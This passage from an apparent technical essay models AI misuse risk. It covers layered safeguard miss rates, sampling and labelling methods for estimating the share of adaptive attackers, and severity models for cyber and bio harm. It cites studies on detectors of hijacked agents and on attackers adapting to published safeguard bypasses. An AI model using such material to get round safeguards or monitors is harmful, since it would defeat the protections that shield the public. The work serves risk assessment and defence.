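Some developers and regulators may prefer to skip these choices and apply the worst case to every population, which is close to Srivastava's default of keeping the full range. This rule is simple, and it errs in the safe direction if the miss rates are right. It also leaves less room for motivated choices. A developer who wants to release a model has an incentive to conclude that its users are mostly harmless and its layers are diverse, and a regulator would struggle to prove that a β of 0.2 should have been 0.5.

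*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* objects that bounds which assume nothing about dependence are often uninformative. For four components that must all work, the guaranteed reliability falls to zero once their average reliability drops to 75%. The objection is weaker for safeguards because a hazardous request has to pass every layer, so even in the worst case its chance of getting through is no higher than the miss rate of the best layer.

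The stronger objection is that assuming the worst case for every population leaves out the benefit of layers that fail differently. In the main example, refusal training stops 64% of the opportunistic requests that the output classifier would have missed, which reduces J from 10% to 3.6%. Under the worst-case assumption, it stops none of them. A developer following the rule would put all its effort into improving one layer and have no reason to add a second that fails differently, even though Eslamimehr's result supports adding one.

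Assuming the worst case for every population can also lead developers to focus on the wrong users. Suppose each layer in the main example missed only 1% of adaptive requests, with everything else unchanged. Under a uniform worst case, the total would be 0.149, with each population contributing about a third. With the separate assumptions from the main example, the total would be 0.073, and attackers would account for over two-thirds of it. Nobody has shown that the incidental users' share is in fact smaller, which is a fair objection to the separate assumptions. A joint test on incidental requests would be better evidence than either assumption, and it would take little effort because those requests are fixed texts.

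The uniform rule is also easier to game than it seems. J equals the smallest miss rate, so a developer can lower the whole estimate by testing just one layer on easy requests. Separate assumptions offer more opportunities for this, but they also require the developer to state which population's requests produced each number.

Developers should still claim credit for diversity only as far as tests can support it. Srivastava suggests comparing results with a control switched on and off, then dividing the upper limit with it on by the lower limit with it off. In his hypothetical example, harm follows 12 of 40 failures without the control and 1 of 80 with it. The raw figures imply a 96% reduction, but the ratio of the limits is 0.41, so the developer could claim only a 59% reduction.

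The most defensible approach is to assume the worst case for each population unless there is evidence to justify a different assumption for that population. When the layers are weak, this default raises the estimate only slightly, from 2.02 with separate assumptions to 2.10 in the main example. With the stronger layers it doubles the estimate, which is a good reason to run the joint tests.

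## Estimating each population's share from traffic

In the running example, adaptive attackers send 0.1% of the hazardous requests. A developer with a real system has to estimate that share from its own logs, and can use survey statisticians' standard procedure for measuring rare groups. The developer decides which traffic the estimate covers, draws a random sample that gives suspicious requests a higher chance of selection, and assigns each sampled request to a population. It then weights the results to undo the uneven sampling, corrects for labelling mistakes and reports an interval around the estimate.

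### Drawing and reweighting the sample

The sampling frame is the traffic from which the sample is drawn. For a misuse estimate, it should include every request from a fixed period, whether or not the safeguards flagged or refused it. A frame of only flagged requests would leave out every attacker who had avoided detection. The labeller, a person or model, classifies each sampled request by whether it is hazardous and which population sent it. To keep the arithmetic short, the examples below start from the million requests already known to be hazardous.

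A simple random sample wastes most of the labelling effort. Among 10,000 requests there would be about ten adaptive ones, and by chance there could easily be as few as 4 or as many as 17. Suppose instead that the developer has a rough risk score for each request. In this invented case, 20,000 requests have a high score, and they include 800 of the 1,000 adaptive ones. The developer samples 5,000 requests from each group:

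| Risk score | Requests | Sampled | Adaptive requests in sample | Requests each one represents | Estimated adaptive requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 4 | 800 |
| Low | 980,000 | 5,000 | about 1 | 196 | about 200 |

Adaptive requests make up 2% of this sample, which is 20 times their true share. The weights in the fifth column correct for this oversampling. Each weight is one divided by the probability of selecting a request from that group, so a request with a 1 in 4 chance of selection counts as four.

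The estimate of 1,000 adaptive requests has a standard error of about 200, compared with 315 for a simple random sample of the same size. Nearly all of the error comes from the low-risk group, where each adaptive request found in the sample adds 196 to the estimate. The developer has therefore sampled too many high-risk requests and too few low-risk ones. Sampling 2,200 high-risk and 7,800 low-risk requests would reduce the standard error to about 175.

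### Pinterest's daily measurement

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest has run every day for over a year. The system measures the share of views that go to content violating a given policy. An item's chance of being sampled depends on its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's moderation models. A language model then labels the sampled items using instructions that policy experts have reviewed.

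The estimate is a ratio of two weighted sums. For the adaptive population's share of hazardous requests, the same formula would be

π̂ = Σ (aᵢ ÷ pᵢ) ÷ Σ (hᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of drawing request i, hᵢ is 1 if the request is hazardous, and aᵢ is 1 if it is hazardous and comes from an adaptive attacker. The numerator estimates the number of adaptive requests and the denominator estimates N, the number of hazardous requests, both up to the same constant, which cancels. Survey statisticians call this a Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator. Pinterest's version also multiplies each item by its views because it measures what users saw, whereas a misuse estimate counts each request once.

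Pinterest uses the risk score only to choose what to label. A bad score therefore makes the estimate less precise without pushing it up or down. Dobi and colleagues checked this in a simulation by making the score progressively worse at telling violations from harmless content. The average error stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, while the interval became 27% and then 63% wider. This matters for misuse because an attacker who has learned to look harmless will have a low score. Such an attacker is unlikely to be sampled but gets a large weight in the estimate when they are.

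The simulation also shows how strongly sampling should favour suspicious items. Sampling in proportion to views times the score made the interval 46% narrower than sampling by views alone. Using the fourth power of the score instead made the interval almost three times as wide as with the plain score, even though a fifth of the sampled items were violations. This happened because a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate. In production, Pinterest uses the plain score, and its samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

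Every request must have some chance of being selected, because weighting can't correct for requests that could never be drawn. Pinterest gives unscored content the day's median score and adds a small constant to every score. A misuse sample needs a similar rule for new accounts, because they have no history to score and banned attackers are likely to use them.

Pinterest breaks down its daily sample by country, by age of content and by the part of the site where people saw the content. A developer could likewise use a single sample to estimate all three population shares, both overall and for each access tier, though the sample might include too few attackers from a small tier to give a useful estimate.

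A Pinterest reviewer can usually tell from a picture and its caption whether they violate a policy. A misuse labeller needs to see the rest of the conversation and the account's earlier activity as well as the message, because a nurse and an adaptive attacker may send the same text. This makes labelling misuse slower, more intrusive and probably less accurate.

### Correcting for labelling mistakes

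Two numbers describe a labeller. The recall, r, is the proportion of adaptive requests that it identifies as adaptive. The false positive rate, f, is the proportion of other requests that it wrongly calls adaptive. The labeller therefore reports attackers at a rate of

observed rate = rπ + f(1 − π)

where the first term counts real attackers and the second counts everyone mistaken for one. Solving for π gives

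π = (observed rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

Epidemiologists use this correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, for imperfect medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that it fails if r equals f, because the labeller is then equally likely to flag attackers and non-attackers.

Suppose the true share is 0.001, r is 0.8 and f is 0.001. In every 1,000 requests, the labeller correctly flags 0.8 on average and wrongly flags about one, so the observed rate is about 0.0018. More than half of the flagged requests are not from attackers, even though the labeller is right about 99.9% of non-attackers' requests. If f were 0.01, about 93% of the flagged requests would be false detections.

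If the developer knows r and f exactly, the formula recovers the true share of 0.001. If it knows only that f lies between 0.0005 and 0.0015, the corrected share could be anywhere from 0.0016 down to 0.00037. Uncertainty about recall affects the estimate less here. With f fixed at 0.001, varying recall from 0.7 to 0.9 changes the share from 0.0011 to 0.0009.

Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about rare violations in general. The relative error from false positives is roughly f ÷ π, which grows without limit as π falls, whereas missed violations can at most reduce the estimate to zero. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling instructions to minimise false positives while keeping recall acceptable. It normally publishes the uncorrected rate, but corrects it when f reaches about a tenth of that rate. In the example, f is over half the observed rate, so a developer looking for attackers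 would always need to correct it.

Measuring such a small f takes a great deal of checking. To fix an f of 0.001 to within 0.0002 at 95% confidence, someone has to establish the true population of about

1.96² × 0.001 × 0.999 ÷ 0.0002² ≈ 96,000

non-attackers and compare it with the labeller's answer. Even then, an error of 0.0002 in f moves the corrected share by a quarter.

Checking a test on only a few samples can give false reassurance. In *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, Brownstein and Chen (2021) examined antibody tests from the Covid-19 pandemic. One test produced no false positives in 80 uninfected samples. But if 1% of a population had antibodies, the data were still compatible with anywhere from 0% to 86% of the test's positive results being wrong. For another test, checked on more than 5,000 uninfected samples, the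 range was 9% to 25%.

### Putting an interval on the share

The interval has to include the uncertainty about r and f as well as the chance involved in drawing the sample. The approximate variance of the corrected share is

[Var(observed rate) + π² Var(r) + (1 − π)² Var(f)] ÷ (r − f)²

When attackers are rare, π² is tiny, so the variance of r contributes little, while the variance of f has almost its full weight. In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant people who took a rapid HIV test tested positive, or 5.3%. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from the estimate of f, which was based on 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive.

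Suppose a developer labels 100,000 randomly chosen hazardous requests and has investigators check a separate random sample of 96,000. With the same r and f, the corrected share of 0.001 has a 95% interval from about 0.0006 to 0.0014, so even after this much work the estimate is uncertain by 40% in either direction.

Prediction-powered inference can make better use of the investigators' time than the Rogan–Gladen correction. It measures the difference between the labeller's rate and the true rate in the checked sample, then subtracts that difference from the labeller's rate in the larger sample. In the example, it would subtract 0.0008 from 0.0018. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the two methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples. Here, its interval would be about a fifth narrower.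 However, it requires the checked requests to come at random from the same traffic, whereas Rogan–Gladen can use values of r and f measured elsewhere, provided they still apply.

A developer can also investigate every request that the labeller calls adaptive. Out of 100,000 requests, there would be about 180, of which 80 would be real. If the investigators are reliable, this removes the false positives, so f no longer matters. Dividing 80 by a recall of 0.8 gives 100 attackers' requests per 100,000, a share of 0.001, with an interval from 0.0008 to 0.0012. This interval is narrower than before, and the design needs 180 investigations instead of the other design's 96,000. However, the correction now depends entirely on recall. If recall could be anything from 0.6 to 0.9, the interval widens to between 0.0007 and 0.0016.

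Recall is also the number a developer is most likely to get wrong. The obvious way to measure it is to run the labeller on requests from attackers the developer has already caught, who are probably easier to recognise than the rest. Suppose the labeller identifies 80% of the requests from caught attackers but only 20% of the requests from attackers in general. The observed rate is then 0.0012. Correcting it with a recall of 0.8 gives a share of 0.00025, which is a quarter of the true share, and the developer could not detect the error from the calculation alone.

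### Why error rates don't carry over

The false positive rate f is an average over everyone who isn't an attacker, so it changes when the mix of those people changes. Suppose the labeller wrongly labels 5% of opportunistic requests and 0.05% of incidental ones as adaptive. With the shares in the running example, f is 0.001. If the opportunistic share doubles from 1% to 2% after a trick spreads online, f rises to 0.0015, even though the labeller's error rate for each kind of user is unchanged. A developer who kept the old f would report an adaptive share of 0.0016 when the true share was still 0.001.

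In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied programs that detect when an outsider has redirected an AI agent through planted instructions. When 2% of sessions contained an attack, only 7.6% of one detector's alerts were correct. That figure ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on what proportion of the harmless sessions looked suspicious. In the eleven published evaluations they reviewed, attacks made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, so the share of correct alerts in those tests is a poor guide to the share in traffic where attacks are rare.

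The developer can correct for the labeller's mistakes by measuring its error rates separately for each true population. With three populations, the developer can write one equation for the observed rate of each label and solve for the three shares together. The error rates also have to reflect the uneven sampling. Pinterest has people recheck a random part of each day's sample and gives those items the same weights it uses in the estimate. Dobi and colleagues warn that a test set chosen for convenience would give the wrong rates if risky content is harder to label.

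Replacing the labelling model changes the rates too. On one Pinterest policy, recall varied by 18 percentage points across the single models tested, and the false positive rate varied by about 7 points. Test sets like this probably contain more borderline cases than ordinary traffic. Even so, 0.001 is a demanding standard for f, and a provider's unannounced model update could easily push f above it.

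The correction sometimes exposes bad error rates. If the observed rate is 0.0008 and the developer believes that f is 0.001, the corrected share is negative. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that this happens often. A negative share can arise by chance in a small sample, but Edwards and colleagues explain that it can also mean the error rates came from a setting unlike the one under study. A developer who replaced the negative value with zero would ignore this possible problem with the error rates and treat an uninformative result as evidence of no attackers.

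### When the sample contains no attackers

If a perfect labeller finds no adaptive requests in a random sample of 3,000 hazardous ones, the adaptive share is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence, by the same rule of three that bounded the miss rates. With a recall of 0.8, the bound rises to 0.125%. The adaptive share in the running example is 0.1%, so a developer could find no adaptive requests in such a sample even when attackers cause nearly all of the expected loss.

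An uneven sample can hide the same problem. In the earlier example, a sample of 5,000 requests from the low-risk group would contain about one adaptive request on average, so there is a 36% chance that it contains none. The estimate would then be around 800 adaptive requests, with an apparent standard error of only about 50, because the usual formula gives zero variance for 5,000 identical labels. But a sample with none is compatible with up to about 590 adaptive requests in the whole low-risk group, and the upper limit has to include them.

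If a labeller with unknown recall flags nothing, that result puts no bound on the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a food-ordering agent with an automatic check for faulty conversations. The check flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't help when the observed rate is zero, because the corrected rate is zero if the false-positive rate f is zero and negative otherwise.

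This happened because the check that produced the official result reported a failure only when the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule, and didn't use notes from the language model that reviewed the conversations. That model often flagged problems, and in a larger set it flagged a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. The numbers come from one small company's product, and the test conversations were deliberately difficult, but the same mistake could happen anywhere.

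A developer can test how often the labeller misses attacks by secretly mixing red-team conversations into the sample. If the labeller finds 40 of 50 planted attacks, its recall is about 80%, and finding none in the real traffic is some evidence that attacks are rare there. That recall estimate applies only to attackers who behave like the red team.

### Estimating the attackers nobody has caught

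Epidemiologists have another method for counting cases when no single record lists them all. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch, tag and release some, then check how many in the next catch have tags. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains how two disease registers can replace the two catches.

Suppose automated monitoring has identified 60 adaptive attackers and outside tips have identified 40, with 12 on both lists. Monitoring found 12 of the 40 attackers known from tips, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all attackers, there must be 60 ÷ 0.3, or 200. The two lists together name 88 people, so 112 remain unidentified. To get a share of traffic, the developer still has to multiply the number of attackers by their average number of hazardous requests.

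The calculation depends on the lists being independent. If appearing on one list makes an attacker more likely to appear on the other, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes how this arises in hospitals, where the staff who code a diagnosis for one database often also report the case to another. A company's lists have the same problem if its investigators start from automated alerts.

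Lists can also depend on each other when the people who compile them have no contact. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* notes that differences in how easily people are caught are enough to cause this. Suppose there are 100 clumsy attackers and 400 careful ones, and each list catches half of the clumsy attackers and 5% of the careful ones. Each list then contains 50 clumsy and 20 careful attackers, and the lists share 25 clumsy attackers and one careful one. Pooling the groups gives an estimate of 70 × 70 ÷ 26, or about 190 attackers, when there are 500. The estimate is too low because of the same covariance that makes independent safeguards look correlated in mixed traffic.

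Splitting the groups gives the right answer on average, but the estimate for careful attackers depends on a single shared name. By chance, there could have been two shared names, which would have lowered the estimate from 400 to 200, or none, which would have made an estimate impossible.

Testing whether two lists are independent takes a third source, as *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* notes. It cites a study of drug users in three English cities that used five sources, including arrest records, treatment reports and syringe exchanges. The review of French databases also recommends at least three sources, but found only one study that had used three. A third list for AI misuse might come from another company, since providers sometimes investigate the same attacker. Even with three lists, a group can be missing from all of them.

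Two other errors push the estimate up. If an attacker uses different accounts and the developer can't link them, one person on both lists looks like two people. Failing to recognise 6 of the 12 shared attackers above would double the estimate to 400. Bans have a similar effect, because an attacker banned after appearing on the first list may not be there to appear on the second. Because these errors push the estimate up and unequal detection pushes it down, a developer can't safely treat capture–recapture as either an upper or a lower limit. It works better as a rough check on the sampled share, and a large disagreement between the two would suggest that the labeller's recall is wrong.

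### Why ban counts aren't shares

The enforcement totals that companies publish can be misleading as evidence about attackers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, and its July 2026 update lists 11.4 million for January to June 2026, nearly eight times as many.

These bans cover violations of Anthropic's usage policy, its terms of service and its rules on which regions may use its products. The totals aren't broken down by reason, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 11.4 million accounts had sent a hazardous request. It would be 114,000 accounts if 1% had, but only 1,140 if 0.01% had. The rise in bans could reflect more misuse, better detection, stricter enforcement of the regional rules or a wave of automated sign-ups, and each would affect a risk estimate differently.

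Appeals don't settle the matter either. Users appealed about 3.5% of the bans in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%. A larger fraction of the bans may have been mistakes in the second period. However, people who appeal aren't a random sample of banned users, and an attacker with a disposable account has little reason to appeal. Calculating the false positive rate also requires the number of innocent accounts that were not banned, which the totals omit.

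Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) is more detailed, but it covers only accounts banned for malicious cyber activity, 832 of them between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware. Because this percentage includes other kinds of preparation and excludes attackers who weren't banned, it can't be used as the share of Anthropic's cyber attackers who write malware, or to estimate their share of all users.

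The full report, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), included an account only if automated safeguards or investigators found it, Anthropic banned it under its cyber rules, and there was enough detail about its activity to classify the techniques. The last condition probably favours people who did a lot with the model. As an invented example, suppose 3,000 of 10,000 attackers write malware, and 20% of them leave enough detail, compared with 4% of the others. The analysis would then include 600 malware writers and 280 others, so malware writers would make up 68% of the accounts in the study but 30% of the attackers.

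Trends in a selected group are just as hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, though they also saw more attackers asking for help inside networks they had already broken into. Their risk score is based partly on Anthropic's own safety classifiers, so using it to define the adaptive population would be circular.

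The 832 accounts would still be useful for testing a labeller. One that recognised only half of them would be inadequate. A high score would be weaker evidence that the labeller works, because Anthropic had already found all of these accounts.

AI companies can measure rare groups in their traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so the choice of unit changes the figure sevenfold. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change such low figures substantially, and that detecting enough cases to be useful requires accepting some false positives. Attackers' share would be harder to estimate because they are more likely than people in a mental health crisis to try to hide from a classifier.

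### Traffic that the sample can't reach

The estimate covers only requests that the developer can read. If customers with Zero Data Retention send a tenth of all hazardous requests, and attackers account for 0.1% of the rest, the overall adaptive share could be anywhere from 0.09% to just over 10%. The developer has to narrow that range with an assumption. If it assumes that attackers are at most five times as common in the traffic it cannot read as in the traffic it can, the upper limit falls to 0.14%. The developer should report this assumption with the estimate, because sampling the readable traffic cannot test it.

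Where contracts and the law allow it, the developer could run the labeller before deleting a request and keep only the label and the sampling weight. That would extend the frame without storing conversations. Investigators still couldn't check the labels afterwards, so they would have to estimate r and f from other traffic, whose users may behave differently.

Privacy also limits how a developer can use the traffic it stores. Pinterest's labeller is shown content without being told who posted it, but a misuse labeller needs an account's history. Checking 96,000 non-attackers would require people to read the conversations of users who had done nothing wrong, and many of those conversations would be about medicines, chemistry or security. Investigating only the flagged requests is less intrusive as well as cheaper. The developer should still check some unflagged requests, because otherwise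 it won't learn what the labeller misses.

Linking accounts improves recall, because some attackers spread their work over several accounts or several companies' models. A labeller who sees only one account's history is unlikely to recognise these attackers' requests as adaptive.

Finally, the interval describes traffic in the period that the developer sampled, but the estimate of yearly loss is about the future, and a few people can change the adaptive share. If the 1,000 adaptive requests came from five campaigns of 200 requests each, chance alone could bring anywhere from one to ten campaigns the following year, or 200 to 2,000 requests, even if the original count was exact. Repeating the sample every month would show how much the share varies and reveal a new campaign sooner than an annual survey would.

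## Weighting by severity and adding up the total

Traffic samples and safeguard tests show how many hazardous requests from each population get past the safeguards. The remaining input, the loss per passed request (L), is the hardest to estimate because developers can count requests and refusals but rarely see what a user does with an answer.

### Building the loss per passed request

L counts only the harm that the system adds, so for an attacker who collects several answers towards one aim,

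L = (p_with × D_with − p_without × D_without) ÷ passed requests per campaign

where p is the chance that the campaign ends in a harmful act and D is the damage if it does, first with the system's answers and then without them. If the answers change only the chance, the bracket becomes (p_with − p_without) × D.

In the running example, the adaptive population's L of 5,000 could represent campaigns that each have 80 passed requests and add 400,000 units of expected harm. For instance, again with invented numbers, the 80 answers might raise a campaign's chance of success from 0.12% to 0.20%, and a success might cause 500 million units of damage. A developer who forgot to subtract the 0.12% baseline would get an L of 12,500.

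The result depends on what attackers are assumed to use without this system. Suppose they would switch to a rival's model and reach a 0.17% chance of success. This system then adds only 0.03 percentage points, and L falls to 1,875. That figure is right for deciding whether to release this one system. But if five companies offer equally helpful models, each can truthfully report that withdrawing its own would not lower the risk, even though the five together raise it. A developer should therefore also report L against a baseline with no AI at all.

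Experts may disagree about the added chance by orders of magnitude, and L has to average over that uncertainty. Suppose the added chance per passed request is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The average of the two chances is about 1 in 20,000, which gives an L of about 25,000. Using their geometric mean, 1 in 100,000, would give an L of only 5,000.

### How published models estimate severity

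*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025 by the AI risk-management organisation SaferAI, presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each model covers one kind of attacker, from hobbyists who send phishing emails to state espionage teams. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage in dollars. It does this once for a baseline with little or no help from AI and again for attackers with full use of an AI system.

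To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, the modellers split each attack into steps from a standard catalogue of attackers' methods and assumed that every step must succeed. They asked experts how likely each step was to succeed if the previous one had. Multiplying these conditional probabilities allows for some dependence between steps.

The experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve security problems of a given difficulty. Nine people did this for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, a language model played five invented experts. In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without them. The results were inconsistent on whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more, so a developer shouldn't assume that L rises most for novices.

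In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to lower the risk. The simulated experts reasoned that current tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which removed some of the rare, very large values and lowered the average. So part of the apparent fall in risk may come from the way the estimates were expressed. In the scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the human experts' increase in total risk was larger, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Both findings support SaferAI's advice not to base decisions on the exact numbers.

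SaferAI left safeguards out because determined attackers could get past them at the time, and it suggests adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets access to the dangerous capability. J can't serve directly as that factor because it is a rate per request, while the factor is the chance that a whole campaign gets the help it needs.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, puts several types of actor into one total. The scenario is an individual or a group of up to five who start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies the number of people with the relevant education and money, the fraction who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the fraction of those who would also overcome practical obstacles such as detection, the yearly rate at which such people would try, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and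 the deaths if it does. Before any help from AI, the three types of actor compare like this:

| Type of actor | People worldwide | Yearly attempts per million capable people | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 0.3 | 0.35% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.01 | 0.05% |

The biologists make up fewer than one in a thousand of these people but account for 70% of the summed chance of an attack. Adaptive attackers are just as rare in the running example and account for an even larger share of the loss.

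Righetti then supposes that an AI system enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps with planning. With no added safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the 14,000 estimate is about 1,200 to 305,000.

These central figures are medians of simulated results, and medians can't be added as means can. This is probably why the last column of the table sums to 0.5% while Righetti's combined figure is 1%. If the simulated death tolls are roughly log-normal, the baseline mean would be about four times the median. A developer who takes L from a model like this should ask for the mean.

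Righetti also found that ability and willingness reinforce each other. Starting from the baseline, raising only science graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, keeps the toll below 10,000 deaths a year. Raising only their rate of trying, to one per million, keeps it below 33,000. Raising both takes it above 100,000. It seems plausible that people who are more likely to succeed are also more willing to try, but the model has no formula for this. Righetti manually doubled the graduates' rate of trying in the AI scenario, and suggests that later work link the two factors.

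### What the average hides

If a catastrophe does 500 million in damage, an L of 5,000 means each passed request adds a 1-in-100,000 chance of one. The adaptive population's 400 passes a year therefore add about a 0.4% chance per year, or one catastrophe every 250 years on average.

In a typical year, adaptive attackers cause no loss, and the total is the 22,945 units from the other two populations, if those losses are fairly steady. The total exceeds 500 million about once in 250 years, so the expected loss of about two million is not close to the total in any year.

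The same L could describe a very different risk. If each passed request had a 1% chance of causing 500,000 units of damage, attackers would cause about four such losses a year. The expected loss would still be two million, but insurers could price it from experience, and the developer would soon notice if the estimate was wrong. Experience is much less useful for checking the estimate of the rarer event, because a decade without a catastrophe has a 96% chance if the yearly risk is 0.4% and an 82% chance if it is 2%.

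A developer should report the chance of exceeding some large loss alongside the average. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion to the cyber models, is meant to produce such estimates, for example the probability that yearly cyber damage exceeds a given amount. Two systems with the same expected loss could fall on opposite sides of a regulator's limit on that probability.

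The cyber models' simulated ranges represent uncertainty about the average yearly damage. The models don't yet estimate how much damage varies from year to year. SaferAI would prefer to model rare, extreme outcomes separately, because they may contribute much of the expected harm and experts find them hard to judge intuitively.

Severity is probably also the largest source of error in the total. The example's total ranges from 1.2 to 2.8 per hazardous request over the previous section's first interval for the adaptive share (0.0006 to 0.0014). If L could be up to ten times lower or higher than 5,000, the total ranges from 0.22 to 20.

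### Simulating years with shared events

The formula for R uses one value for each input, but some inputs change together. To account for this, a simulation generates thousands of possible years. In each one, the computer first draws the events that affect several populations, then sets each population's requests, joint miss rate and losses accordingly. The average over all the years is the expected loss, and the worst years show how large losses can be.

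Suppose that in one year out of ten, somebody publishes a method for bypassing the safeguards. J then rises to 0.5 for the opportunistic population and 1 for the adaptive one, but doesn't change for incidental users, who aren't looking for a bypass.

| Population | Loss per hazardous request, ordinary year | Loss per hazardous request, year with a public bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental | 0.005 | 0.005 |
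| Opportunistic | 0.018 | 0.25 |
| Adaptive | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 2.02 | 5.25 |

The mean is 0.9 × 2.02 + 0.1 × 5.25, or 2.35. A developer who reported only the mean would hide the difference between a bad year, where the expected total is 5.25, and other years, where it is 2.02. The 5.25 is itself an average over many possible bad years. With 1,000 adaptive passes instead of 400, the chance of the 500-million-unit event is about 1% in a bad year and about 0.46% over all years.

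Drawing the bypass separately for each population would leave the mean at 2.35, because the mean of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts are correlated. The distribution would hardly change either, since the adaptive population accounts for most of the total. Sharing the event matters more when the populations contribute similar amounts. Suppose two populations each contribute 1 unit in an ordinary year and 5 in a bad one, and each has a bad year one year in ten. The mean total is 2.8 whether or not their bad years coincide, but the total reaches 10 in one year out of ten if they always coincide and in one out of a hundred if they are independent.

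The mean does change when an event affects two factors that multiply each other. A public bypass would probably attract more opportunists as well as help the existing ones. Suppose it raises their requests from 10,000 to 50,000 a year and their J to 0.5. Their loss is then 1,250,000 in a bad year and 18,000 in an ordinary one, with a mean of 141,200. If the developer multiplies the average number of requests (14,000) by the average J (0.0824) and the L of 50, the result is 57,680, less than half the true mean. Pooling the populations is the same mistake, except that it averages over harmless and dangerous users instead of ordinary and bad years.

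Uncertain estimates can be correlated too. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks a year with a 10% success rate, and another expects 100 attacks with a 50% success rate. They predict 1 and 50 successes, an average of 25.5. A simulation that picked an expert at random separately for each factor would average only 16.5. SaferAI avoids this by taking all the factors in each simulation run from a single expert. It also uses the AI system's benchmark scores as shared inputs, so a more capable system changes several factors at once.

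A misuse simulation should treat the AI system's capability the same way, because a stronger model could raise L for both opportunists and adaptive attackers. It should do the same for measurement errors. If the labeller mistakes some adaptive requests for incidental ones, then in each simulated year, any adjustment for that error that lowers one population's count should raise the other's.

### When attackers respond to the safeguards

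So far, the safeguards have changed how many requests pass but not how many people try. Security analysts have argued about this assumption for years, because they use a similar formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

According to *Danger Zone*, a review by the CTC at West Point of more than 60 works on terrorism risk, the field mostly defines risk by three factors: threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds), and consequence (the damage).

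Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argues that methods based on this formula can be poor guides to where protection is most needed. This is partly because the formula omits correlations between its factors, which can reverse a ranking (Brown and Cox, 2011, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*).

In an invented example, group A sends 10 requests in a quiet week, of which 10% pass, and 90 requests in a week when a bypass is circulating, of which 90% pass. If the two kinds of week are equally common, group A gets an average of 41 requests through per week. Multiplying its average of 50 requests by its average pass rate of 50% gives only 25. Group B always sends 60 requests, of which 60% pass, so it gets 36 through per week. Multiplying the averages therefore wrongly ranks B as the greater threat.

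Separate populations and shared events can represent correlations like this one. The more serious objection is that attackers choose what to do after looking at the defences. Brown and Cox (2011) give an example in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. An attacker can carry out either plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Without protection, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which reduces the deaths to 100,000 if that plan succeeds, or lightly against both, which reduces them to 200,000 if either succeeds.

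Suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether plan B would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, in which case the attacker switches to plan A. An analyst who knows only the two probabilities, even though both are correct, would expect the attacker to choose B and would protect only against B. That saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against both plans saves 576,000.

Attackers on AI systems can often do this kind of research cheaply by sending test requests. Suppose the developer improves the safeguards and halves J for adaptive attackers, from 0.4 to 0.2. The effect on yearly loss depends on how they react:

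| Attackers' reaction | Adaptive requests | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| They send as many requests as before | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000,000 |
| They keep going until they have as many answers as before | 2,000 | 400 | 2,000,000 |
| Half of them give up | 500 | 100 | 500,000 |

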